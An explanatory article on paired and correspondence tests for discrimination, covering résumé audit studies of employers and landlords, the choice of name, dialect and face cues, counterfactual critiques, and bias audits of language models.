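# Adversarial tests for bias in human and AI decisions

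## What a bias test of a decision-maker is

A bias test of a decision-maker is an experiment that presents specially built cases to a person, an organisation or a computer program to find out whether its decisions consistently favour or disfavour some group. In the simplest version, an employer receives two copies of a résumé that are identical except for the name, which is Emily Walsh on one and Lakisha Washington on the other. Suppose the employer invites only Emily to an interview. Qualifications cannot explain the choice, because they are the same on both copies. Either the name influenced the employer or the difference was due to chance, for example because the second copy arrived at the end of a long afternoon.

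Comparing how groups fare in real life can't settle whether a decision-maker is biased, though it is the more obvious method. In the late 1990s Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be unemployed, and those in work earned nearly 25 percent less. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, start from these figures and explain why they don't show how employers treat applicants. Employers see things about applicants that surveys leave out, so two workers who look alike in a researcher's data may look different to the person hiring. A gap could therefore come from how employers treat the groups or from differences that researchers can't see. Equal hiring rates could also hide a bias if applicants from the less favoured group were stronger in ways the survey missed.

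Building the cases removes this problem. The tester writes the applications, and so knows everything the employer will read, then assigns names to them at random. On average, this spreads strong and weak résumés evenly between the two groups of names, along with any features nobody thought to measure.

### From matched actors to random names

In 1967 Political and Economic Planning, a British research organisation, tested for discrimination by sending matched actors to apply for the same jobs and homes in England. The sociologist Anthony Heath, in *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*, calls this experiment a world first that paved the way for Britain's Race Relations Act of 1968. Two years after the experiment, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke used letters instead of actors. According to the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*, they compared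 applicants named John or Mary Robinson with applicants named Errol or Eva Gardiner, which suggested a West Indian background, and with applicants who had Indian names such as Santokh Singh. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, say the advantage of letters is control, because the researcher chooses every word and can publish the letters so that readers can judge how well the applicants were matched.

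In the United States the method began with housing. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), a report by the federal housing department (HUD), describes how about 300 Black and 300 white testers, in matched pairs, looked for homes advertised in the newspapers of 40 metropolitan areas in the spring of 1977. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* credits HUD with pioneering these studies, though the British tests with actors began ten years earlier. American researchers later sent pairs of testers to job interviews too. However, two people are never quite identical, and testers who know the purpose of a study may unintentionally behave in ways that confirm what they expect.

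Bertrand and Mullainathan returned to written applications, on a much larger scale. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers, for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and used résumés from each city to apply for jobs in the other, substituting local schools and employers. They sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones before adding names. They chose the first names most distinctive of each racial group in Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the birth records but failed this check.

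Most ads got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one résumé in each pair was randomly given a Black-sounding name. The four had to differ because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice. But across the experiment, each résumé went out sometimes with a Black-sounding name and sometimes without one, so the differences between the résumés sent to any one ad average out over many ads.

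Résumés with white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, received callbacks (phone calls or emails inviting the applicant to interview) 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for résumés with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. This is a gap of 3.20 percentage points, or about 50 percent more callbacks for the white-sounding names. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience would. The ratio was almost the same in both cities, and the gap was no smaller among employers who described themselves in their ads as "Equal Opportunity".

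The experiment measured only callbacks, so it doesn't show who would have got the job or at what wage, and it covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. Some employers may also have missed the racial cue in the names, and others may have read it as a sign of social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for class by looking up how much schooling the mothers of babies with each name had. If class drove the result, names from better-educated families should have drawn more callbacks within each group (Black women, Black men, white women and white men). Instead, they tended to draw fewer in all four groups. With about nine names per group, this is weak evidence against the class explanation.

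### Tilt and noise

A single pair of résumés can't distinguish bias from noise. Noise is variation in decisions on the same case that follows no consistent direction, whereas a systematic bias keeps its direction over many cases. Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted their results ad by ad and found both. Employers treated the two groups equally in 88 percent of ads, mostly because they called nobody in 83 percent. They favoured the white-sounding names in 111 ads and the Black-sounding names in 46.

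If the names had made no difference, those 157 lopsided ads should have split roughly in half, and a split as uneven as 111 to 46 would almost never happen by chance. But anyone who had tested just one employer, and happened to pick one of the 46, would have concluded that the bias ran the other way. And if chance produced most of those 46, it presumably produced a similar number of the 111, and we can't tell from the data which ones.

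### The counterfactual question

Each of these tests is meant to show whether the decision would have changed if one feature had been different and everything else the same. This is called a counterfactual question. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) explains the idea with Dr. Seuss's children's book *The Sneetches*, in which creatures with stars on their bellies enjoy privileges that those without stars lack, until a machine arrives that can add and remove stars. With such a machine, a researcher could see how the same Sneetch fares with and without a star.

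Human applicants have no such machine. Write Y(w) for the outcome an applicant would get if the employer took her to be white, and Y(b) for the outcome if the employer took her to be Black. The effect of perceived race on her case is Y(w) − Y(b), and one of the two terms is always missing. Random assignment gets round this by giving up on the individual and comparing averages:

average effect = E(Y | white-sounding name) − E(Y | Black-sounding name)

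E stands for the average, and Y is 1 for a callback and 0 for none. For Boston and Chicago, the difference is 0.0965 − 0.0645 = 0.032. This figure describes the whole set of ads, so it doesn't establish what happened to any one applicant.

American courts ask much the same question. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court read "because of" in federal employment law as requiring a but-for test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes, so an employer who weighed both an applicant's experience and name may still have decided because of the name.

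Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule applied to everyone disadvantages one group more than another. Suppose a firm hires only people who live within five miles. It treats Emily and Lakisha alike if their résumés list the same address, so swapping the names reveals no difference, even if hardly any Black families live within five miles. Detecting that disadvantage requires other measures. The legal standing of disparate impact is changing in the United States. The Education Department dropped it as a standard for schools in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), but it remains part of the employment statute, according to the law firm Ogletree.

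Some scholars reject the counterfactual model. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that it is the wrong account of discrimination, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024), question the habit of equating an effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. A study of car dealers described in *Testing discrimination in practice* illustrates the problem. Black and white testers wore similar clothes and followed the same script, but the researchers did not try to even out their accents. The tester has to decide before starting whether an accent is part of what it is to be Black or white, or a separate feature that a fair comparison should hold fixed, and the answer can change the size of the gap. These objections don't undo the finding that names changed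 callbacks, but they do mean that keeping "everything else the same" involves choosing what to hold fixed.

### Motives and wrongs

Economists divide discrimination by its motive. Taste-based discrimination comes from preferences unrelated to how well someone would do the job, such as dislike of a group or a liking for people similar to oneself. Statistical discrimination means judging an individual by beliefs about the average or spread of their group. Either can produce the same gap in callbacks, and *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* points out that correspondence tests have been better at demonstrating discrimination than at explaining it. The distinction may not matter much legally, because an employer who uses race as a shortcut for guessing skill is still treating people differently because of race.

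Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for employers' motive by comparing callback rates for stronger and weaker résumés. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black-sounding names. Neither theory easily explains the smaller gain. Employers who use race to fill in missing information should respond more when a Black applicant supplies it, and employers acting on distaste give up more by rejecting a better applicant. The researchers tentatively suggest that some employers with many résumés to read stop reading one when they see a Black-sounding name. This can be only a partial explanation, because on a second measure of résumé quality the rate for Black-sounding names rose clearly, from 5.37 to 8.60 percent, though still by less than the rate for white-sounding names.

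"Bias" can be purely descriptive, meaning a consistent shift in decisions when some feature changes. In the same experiment, an extra year of experience was worth 0.4 percentage points, which is also a consistent shift, but few people would object to it. Whether a shift is wrong depends on what the decision is for and what the decision-maker owes the people it affects. Finding no shift doesn't settle whether the decisions are fair either, and *Testing discrimination in practice* warns against treating a passed test as a certificate of fairness.

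### Three designs

A paired test compares decisions on two cases that are identical except for one chosen feature. A correspondence test uses fictitious written applications, while an in-person test sends two trained, matched people to apply for the same job, home or loan. Testers can also run a paired test on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. With a model, the two résumés can match exactly apart from the chosen feature, because each goes to the model in a separate conversation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models this way. A paired test measures the feature's average effect over the decisions the tester sampled. With enough applications to each company, it can measure the average effect for a single employer, as in an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters that sent about 83,000 applications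 to 108 large firms.

A tester can study one person's judgement by giving them the same case twice in different contexts. For example, a specialist assesses a file, and some weeks later the tester gives it back with the same evidence but different context, perhaps that a colleague has reached the opposite view. If the verdict changes, the specialist's judgement of that file was unstable. The new context may not be the reason, since people also change their minds about files that come back unchanged, so the tester should also give back some unchanged files for comparison.

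There is good reason to suspect the story, though. The National Research Council describes an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983) in which people watched a video of a child giving a mixed performance on an oral test. Those who had first seen her in a poor setting rated her well below her school grade, and those who had first seen her in a well-off setting rated her at grade level. People who saw only the setting, without the test, said they had too little information and put her at grade level. The test video seems to have given viewers evidence they could interpret to fit their expectations. Each viewer judged the child under only one background, so the experiment shows a difference between groups. To show that an individual's judgment shifts, a test would have to repeat the case with the same person.

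In red-teaming, the tester searches for inputs that make the decision-maker decide with bias, instead of making a fixed comparison. The tester might change a name, then a hobby, then a phrase, keeping whatever affects the decision and building on it. This suits computer programs, which can process thousands of variants of one application, whereas a person would grow suspicious. If a failure recurs when the tester repeats the input, that establishes that the failure exists. It doesn't show how common the failure is, because the tester went looking for it, and a list of a hundred failures could come from two hundred attempts or a million. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its strength as evidence depends on how much effort and imagination went into it.

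## Choosing what to vary and how to signal it

To build a paired test, a tester has to choose a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, and a way to signal it to the decision-maker. Choosing the characteristic is usually easier, since the law lists the protected ones and the tester can tell from the type of decision which of them to worry about. People seldom state their race on a résumé or when asking a chatbot for advice, so the tester has to use a cue: a name, an explicit label, a dialect, a record of earlier conversations or a photograph. Each cue also conveys other information, and the decision-maker may be reacting to that.

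### Names

Names are the usual cue because almost every application has one, they don't arouse suspicion, and the tester can change them without changing anything else. But people infer many things from a name, and they don't all infer the same things. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked survey respondents what race they associated with a series of names. Respondents were less likely to identify a name as Black if it was more common among highly educated Black mothers, like Jalen or Nia, than if it was more common among less educated Black mothers, like DaShawn or Tanisha. A tester who wants an unmistakable racial signal will therefore tend to choose names that also suggest less schooling.

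Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured what people infer about class from names, using 151,899 judgements of 1,000 names by 11,530 respondents. Respondents guessed that someone with a typically Black name had less education and a lower income than someone with a white or Asian name, and they guessed lower still for Hispanic names. In one of the five surveys, the researchers told respondents the person's degree. Respondents still put Black-named people in a lower class than white-named people with the same degree, though the difference was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university. These findings weaken the check for class in the Boston and Chicago résumé experiment, where Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up mothers' actual schooling. Employers act on what they believe about a name,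 and Crabtree and colleagues point out that Americans often misjudge economic facts.

Names also suggest an age. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) collected age guesses for 228 names from 830 people, and the average guesses ranged from 16 for Cayden to the mid-sixties for Deloris. Names that sounded Black mostly also sounded young. Leroy was the only name that respondents clearly read as both Black and over 40. Respondents also judged the Black names from the Boston and Chicago experiment to be younger, on average, than the white ones, so a preference for older applicants might explain part of the racial gap it found. That part is probably small, because the résumés contained better evidence of age than a first name. Checking birth records would not have revealed the problem, because the guesses were sometimes decades away from the true average age. Johfre found that names signaled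 class only weakly, but she asked about the parents' education, while Crabtree and colleagues asked about the person.

The remedy is to ask people what a name suggests before using it. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 of those first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. A tester can use such ratings to find Black and white names that match on, for example, perceived class or how foreign they sound. But matching on class can weaken the signal of race. Gaddis found that people less often recognise a Black name as Black if educated mothers favour it.

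Where the name appears also matters. In an email experiment, the sender line may show a name before the recipient opens the message. If some recipients ignore the message because of the name, those who open it are no longer comparable across groups. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* proposes either showing every cue before the recipient decides whether to open the email, or keeping everything visible before that point neutral and putting all the cues in the body.

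### Labels and dialect

An explicit label, such as a line stating that the applicant is a Black man, leaves little doubt about race and doesn't change the rest of the text. But few real applications contain such a line, and a decision-maker who reads one may realise that someone is checking for racial bias and answer carefully. People do write in dialect, and it can signal race without mentioning it, but the signal is less clear and using it changes more of the text.

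*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the two can differ. The researchers adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave a language model a tweet in African American English or in standard American English, for example one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" or "I am so happy when I wake up". The model then continued a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" and compared the dialects. They used 2,019 tweets with translations that kept the meaning, and 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. The translations isolate grammar and vocabulary, while the unrelated tweets are more realistic, because speakers of different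 dialects tend to write about different things. Both sets gave broadly the same results.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the models were asked openly, but all negative when they were given text in African American English. Across the models, the adjectives tied to the dialect were more negative than those that Americans chose for African Americans in a 1933 survey. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a single text was the only evidence, they chose to convict in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty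 over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

The researchers ran further experiments with Appalachian English and with garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't adequately explain the pattern. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human ratings of its answers. GPT-3.5 had better associations with the label but not with the dialect. Anyone testing with labels alone would have seen the improvement and missed the bias against the dialect. The percentages don't transfer to systems in use today, because these models are now old and courts don't decide cases on a single tweet. The findings are still a reason to distrust a test that uses only labels.

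### Faces

A photograph is the natural cue where the decision-maker sees a face, as in a video interview or a hospital ward. It is also the hardest cue to control, because photographs of two people differ in expression, lighting and attractiveness as well as race. Earlier researchers tried to pair photographs that had similar ratings for these features. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, instead used image-generating software to edit the same face. They took 100 greyscale photographs of people in pain and made three altered versions of each, changing skin tone, age or both, which gave them 400 images. Online assessors then rated the movement of particular facial muscles, and the researchers combined these ratings into a standard pain score.

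On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, the white versions averaged 11.93 and the Black versions 10.83, a difference of about 10 percent. On a second site, where all the assessors were Chinese, the averages were 10.60 and 9.56. Faces edited to look older scored 3 to 5 percent higher than younger ones.

Liu and colleagues checked their edits with some care. Neither the assessors nor a program for detecting faked images identified the altered pictures as fakes, face-recognition software matched each edited face to its original, and the positions of points on the face did not shift significantly. That last check would not reveal whether darker skin makes a crease harder to see in a greyscale picture, which could lower the pain score even if the assessor held no beliefs about Black patients. The assessors were online workers, not clinicians. The researchers changed skin tone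 and used more neutral hairstyles but left the facial features alone, because changing those could have altered the apparent pain. This made the comparison cleaner, but it tested only some of the visual cues people associate with race.

### The same group through four cues

The choice of cue would matter little if every cue for a group led to the same conclusion. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts. They tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about some symptoms, what starting salary to ask for, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a dollar figure for the salary questions. The researchers chose questions whose right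 answer does not depend on the user's race or sex.

They signalled race in four ways. A short memory note gave the user's name, drawn from one of three published lists, or stated the user's race outright. A third version put the question itself into African American English, with a native speaker checking every translated component. The fourth placed an earlier conversation in front of the question, taken from real exchanges between chatbots and Black or white Americans. For each question *p* and cue *c* they calculated a shift:

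shift(*c*, *p*) = average answer to *p* with cue *c* − average answer to *p* with no cue

They then correlated the shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means two cues shift the same questions in the same direction and in proportion, and 0 means their effects are unrelated.

Within one racial group, different name lists produced patterns of answers that correlated at about 0.99, though the lists shared few names. Conversations from two different collections correlated at 0.92, and names correlated with explicit labels at 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated with the other kinds of cue at about 0.7, and dialect with the others at only 0.49. Under the same cue, answers to Black and white users correlated at 0.98. So switching from a Black name to a white one changed the pattern of answers far less than switching from a Black name to Black dialect.

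Some of that 0.98 comes from the method. A memory note can shift an answer whatever name it contains, and each shift is calculated by subtracting the same no-cue answer, so noise in that answer tends to push all the correlations up. Most of the shift probably had little to do with race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 36 percent of prompts with Black names from one list and 9 percent with those from another, yet the lists shifted the models' answers almost identically.

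Tonneau and colleagues measured bias as the average outcome for Black users divided by the average for white users. For salary advice from OLMo2, this ratio ranged from 0.920 to 1.006 depending on the cue. The lowest ratio came from dialect, for which the model advised Black users to ask for about 8 percent less than white users. A tester using only dialect would report a serious bias against Black users, while one using only the cue with the highest ratio would report a slight bias in their favour. The researchers looked for such reversals in all nine combinations of task and model, counting only cases where the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. They found at least one reversal in eight combinations for race and eight for gender.

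Not all of these reversals are important. For legal advice from LLaMA, the ratios ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so the most favourable ratio was barely distinguishable from equality. Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how often a test with one cue would disagree with the majority of cues, and got 32.4 percent for race and 22.6 percent for gender. They describe these disagreements as getting the direction wrong, but their count includes cases where one cue showed a gap and the majority showed none. The majority also isn't a neutral standard, because three of the seven or eight cues were name lists, which nearly always agree with each other.

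One reason the sign changes is that the cues differ greatly in how strongly they suggest race to a model. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
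| Names (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two collections) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The other reason is that a cue also changes other features of the prompt. Adding an earlier conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288 and raised its reading level by about five school grades, while dialect lowered the reading level by about two-thirds of a grade. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. OLMo2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, so it must have been responding to the wording. GPT-5.2 suggested about $1,240 more in salary when it had guessed that the user was Black than when it had guessed white, with the question, the cued race and the reading level held constant. Wording and guessed race can therefore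 shift answers in opposite directions, and each cue combines the two effects differently. The dialect comparison is also harder to interpret because its "white" version was standard English, which many Black Americans also write.

The low figures for names are a problem for tests that rely on them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models with names alone. They acknowledge that a weak result could mean that the models barely detected the race that a name was meant to signal. They also warn that their conclusions may not hold for dialect, labels or photographs.

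### Whether race can be switched

Critics of the counterfactual model would not be surprised that each cue gives a different answer. The title of Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian wears white make-up around New York to find out how people treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that testers who can't change a person's race can change the signs of it, as Murphy did, but she objects to what the comparison assumes.

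Attributing the difference in outcomes to race assumes that the two candidates are the same in every other respect. Most scholars hold that racial categories are social, and that slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law created them and gave them their meaning. On this view, race can't be changed while leaving the rest of the person as it was, the way eye colour could. A name or a skin tone is only a sign of the category, and it affects how people interpret everything else. An employer may think differently about the same address, or the same year out of work, depending on the candidate's name. So even if two résumés are identical apart from the name, the employer may not see the candidates as otherwise the same.

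*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, makes the same argument about sex. They doubt that asking how many women Berkeley's mathematics department would admit if every applicant reported a randomly chosen sex would settle whether the department discriminated. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so an experiment that removes them also changes what it means to be a woman. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the objection to computer models and concludes that counterfactual fairness checks might need an incoherent theory of what race is.

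Defenders of testing usually concede that the tester changes perceived race rather than race itself. The employer sees a cue, forms a belief about the applicant's race, and either acts on it or doesn't. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask in response what else that belief contains. In their example, a prosecutor deciding whether to charge a suspect believes he is Black in one version of the file and white in the other. Suppose that believing the suspect is Black leads the prosecutor to assume he is poor. The comparison itself can't show whether that assumption is part of perceiving race or separate from it. If it is part of perceiving race, a tester who holds perceived poverty fixed removes part of the effect. If it is separate, a tester who lets it vary measures two effects at once.

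The same question arises when survey respondents learn that two people have the same degree and still rank the one with a Black-sounding name lower. The tester could treat this as a flaw in the names or as the bias being tested for, depending partly on why respondents do it. If they would rank any Black woman lower, a decision based on that belief looks like racial discrimination. If they rank Tanisha lower but not Nia, the choice of name explains some of the gap. The tester can check this by using both names.

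Whatever race turns out to be, random assignment still supports the narrower claim that changing this cue changed the decisions by this much, with these decision-makers and these applications. But the result measures the effect of the cue, not "the effect of race", and it leaves out whatever race did earlier in the applicant's life, such as limiting which schools she could attend. It also doesn't establish discrimination by itself, if Kohler-Hausmann is right that discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and judges. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't conclude that testing is impossible, but they want testers to say openly what they think perceiving race involves and what fair treatment would be.

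An employer who prefers Emily's résumé to Lakisha's may be reacting to race, class or age. This ambiguity matters little, because it is hard to think of a good reason for the preference in any of these cases. Dialect is harder to judge, because a firm hiring someone to write its letters may have a legitimate interest in how applicants write.

### Several cues, each checked

Testers should use several cues for each characteristic, choose cues that real applicants or users give off, and find out what each one conveys before running the test. For human decision-makers, the tester can ask a separate group to rate every name, photograph or text for the intended characteristic and also for class, age and foreignness. The ratings should be recent, and the raters should resemble the decision-makers, since Johfre found that older people guess older ages for the same names. Including names that differ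 in perceived class within each racial group also helps, because the tester can then check whether the racial gap changes with class.

With a language model, the tester can ask the model in a separate conversation to guess race or sex from each cue, and can measure how much the cue changes the prompt's length and reading level. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated guess is not direct evidence of its internal workings. Still, if a model almost never connects a cue with the group, finding no gap under that cue is weak evidence that the model treats the group equally. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues instead of a single pooled figure. An average would have hidden the 8 percent shortfall in OLMo2's salary advice under dialect, because other cues showed little or no gap.

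## Sending matched applicants to real employers and landlords

Once the cues are checked, a tester can start applying for real jobs and homes. Correspondence tests all use much the same steps, which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) followed on an unusually large scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*.

### From advert to reply

The tester begins by sampling openings, and this choice limits what the results can describe. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sampled newspaper ads, but Kline and colleagues wanted to compare companies. They started from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and split holding companies into brands that hired through their own websites. They kept 108 firms that regularly posted entry-level jobs in many parts of the country, on websites the researchers could use. These firms employed about 15 million people in 2020. The researchers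 aimed to sample 125 jobs at each firm, each in a different county, in five waves of 25. Spreading out the jobs kept one prejudiced manager or one unusual town from determining a firm's result. Because of the pandemic and new technical barriers on some websites, only 72 of the 108 firms received applications in all five waves.

Researchers next write profiles that employers will find believable and worth answering, because a test in which nobody gets a reply can't show a gap. Each of Kline and colleagues' applicants had graduated at 18 from a high school near the job and had held two or three relevant jobs with local employers. Half had a two-year college degree. Some firms required a personality test, so the researchers prepared answers that varied at random but were always good enough to pass. Rental applications are usually simpler, often just an email that may mention family size, smoking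 or pets.

The tester then assigns the cues at random. Kline and colleagues sent each job four pairs of applications, randomly giving one application in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. For each combination of race and sex, they used the nine first names from the Boston and Chicago experiment and ten more from a database of North Carolina speeding tickets. They also randomised sex but did not balance it within pairs, so a job could receive anywhere from zero to eight applications from women. They varied age at random between 22 and 58, and from the second wave, some résumés listed an LGBTQ club or the applicant's pronouns. Because they randomised each feature separately, they could test several characteristics with one set of applications.

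To avoid suspicion, the researchers left a day or two between pairs and never repeated a name, email address or phone number at one firm. Assistants submitted most of the first wave by hand, and software submitted most of the rest. Some vacancies closed early, but 87 percent of the jobs received all eight applications. The researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a favourable reply and how long to wait for one. In rental tests, some researchers count any positive answer and others only an invitation to view the home. Kline and colleagues counted any attempt to contact the applicant by voicemail, email or text message within 30 days. By then, new contacts were arriving at the same rate for both racial groups, so waiting longer would have changed little. The means of contact mattered more, because voicemail accounted for almost the entire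 racial gap. A tester who had monitored only email would have found no clear difference.

The tester should decline every invitation promptly and politely, for example by writing that the applicant has accepted another job. The employer can then offer the interview to someone else.

### Opposite biases in an average of zero

Employers contacted 24 percent of Kline and colleagues' applicants, nearly three times the rate in the Boston and Chicago study. The rate was 25.1 percent for applicants with white names and 23.0 percent for those with Black names. Adjusting for small chance differences between the two sets of résumés left a gap of 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of only 0.17. Employers contacted applicants with white names at a higher rate in 12 of the study's 13 months.

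White names therefore drew about 9 percent more contacts, compared with about 50 percent more in Boston and Chicago. In percentage points, the gaps are much closer, at 2.1 and 3.2. The proportional gap is much smaller mainly because these employers replied to far more applicants of both races. The two experiments covered different kinds of employers, so neither comparison measures a trend. A writer who treated them as a trend could make discrimination appear to have fallen by a third using percentage points, or by four-fifths using proportions.

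The experiment also gives some evidence on whether employers were reacting to the social class a name suggests. Within each race and sex, contact rates didn't differ detectably between first names. But each name was used on only about 1,100 applications, so the test could have missed differences of around one percentage point.

For sex, the average gap was almost exactly zero, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out an average of more than about 0.6 points either way. It would be easy to conclude that employers ignored sex. To see whether they did, Kline and colleagues calculated the gap at each firm and asked how much the firms really differed. The estimated gaps are bound to vary more than the true ones, because each estimate contains noise, so the researchers subtracted the noise. Leaving out a small adjustment for the number of firms, the calculation is:

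variance of true gaps = variance of estimated gaps − average squared standard error

The square root of the result is the standard deviation of the true gaps, which was 2.7 points for sex and 1.9 for race. The average sex gap was zero, so a spread of 2.7 points means that some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods men. The spread was 2.9 points when the researchers used only the part of each firm's gap that recurred from one wave to another, so these tendencies were lasting. For race, the data were consistent with no firm favouring Black applicants, and firms differed in how strongly they favoured white ones.

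The average also hid a difference by race. A female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points for white applicants and lowered it by the same amount for Black applicants. Neither effect is certain by itself, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

Racial gaps in callbacks were smaller at more profitable firms, at federal contractors, and at firms whose callbacks came from a few central phone numbers. These are correlations across 108 companies, so they don't show that a firm would discriminate less if it centralised its hiring. Identifying which firms discriminate is even harder, because among so many firms some will show large gaps by chance.

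### In person or in writing

A correspondence test stops at the first contact. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss bias in interviews, or against applicants with better or worse qualifications than the fictitious ones. An in-person test can follow the process further. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) describes an early example by Neumark, Bank and Van Nort, in which male and female research assistants made 130 applications to restaurants in Philadelphia. At the expensive restaurants, women were less likely than men to get an interview or a job offer.

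Housing testers can also visit homes in person. In a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2023), a tester had phoned a Louisiana apartment complex, asked what was available and arranged to tour a model unit. On such a visit, a tester can record how many homes the agent offers and how the agent describes them. Much of the difference in treatment may now occur at this stage. *The State of Rental Discrimination* (Verhaeghe, Devos and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of American housing tests from 1976 to 2016, which found that agents became much less likely to ignore minority applicants or tell them that an advertised home was no longer available. Differences in how many homes agents recommended or showed, which an email test would mostly miss, also shrank but remained high.

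In-person testers are imperfectly matched, which led Verhaeghe and colleagues to leave in-person tests out of their analysis. In-person tests of hiring are also rare, mainly because the experiment is hard to keep secret, according to Park and Oh. Every visit requires trained people, so samples tend to be small, and with 130 applications a researcher can detect only large gaps. Written applications avoid the matching problem, and a researcher can send thousands of them. However, even identical applications can produce a misleading gap if employers think one group's unseen abilities vary more.

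Verhaeghe and colleagues expected telephone tests to show less discrimination than email tests, because a landlord can ignore an email but has to say something to a caller. They found no consistent difference, and some of their models suggested more discrimination against ethnic minorities by phone. A caller's accent may be a stronger cue to ethnicity than a name in an email.

A correspondence test is usually the better choice for measuring a gap at the first stage. A tester who suspects that the bias starts at the interview or the viewing has to send people instead.

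### Combining the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, usually as a ratio. In most work on race, the ratio is the minority group's rate of positive replies divided by the majority's, so 1 means equal treatment and 0.80 means the minority group's rate is 20 percent lower.

Park and Oh combined 37 American correspondence tests that varied the applicant's sex, with a total of 243,202 applications. On average, men received about 5 percent fewer callbacks than women, with a confidence interval from 10 percent fewer to 1 percent more. As at the 108 firms, some gaps favoured men and others favoured women. Men applying for nursing jobs got fewer than half as many callbacks as women. The estimates for engineers, lawyers and factory workers favoured men, though each was too imprecise to rule out equal treatment. Employers favoured female applicants more in occupations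 with a higher share of women, but pay, prestige and skill level did not predict the gap. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, found the same pattern in experiments from more than 26 countries. Their *Supplementary Materials for Gender composition predicts gender bias* report an average advantage for women of 1.2 percentage points across 57 studies.

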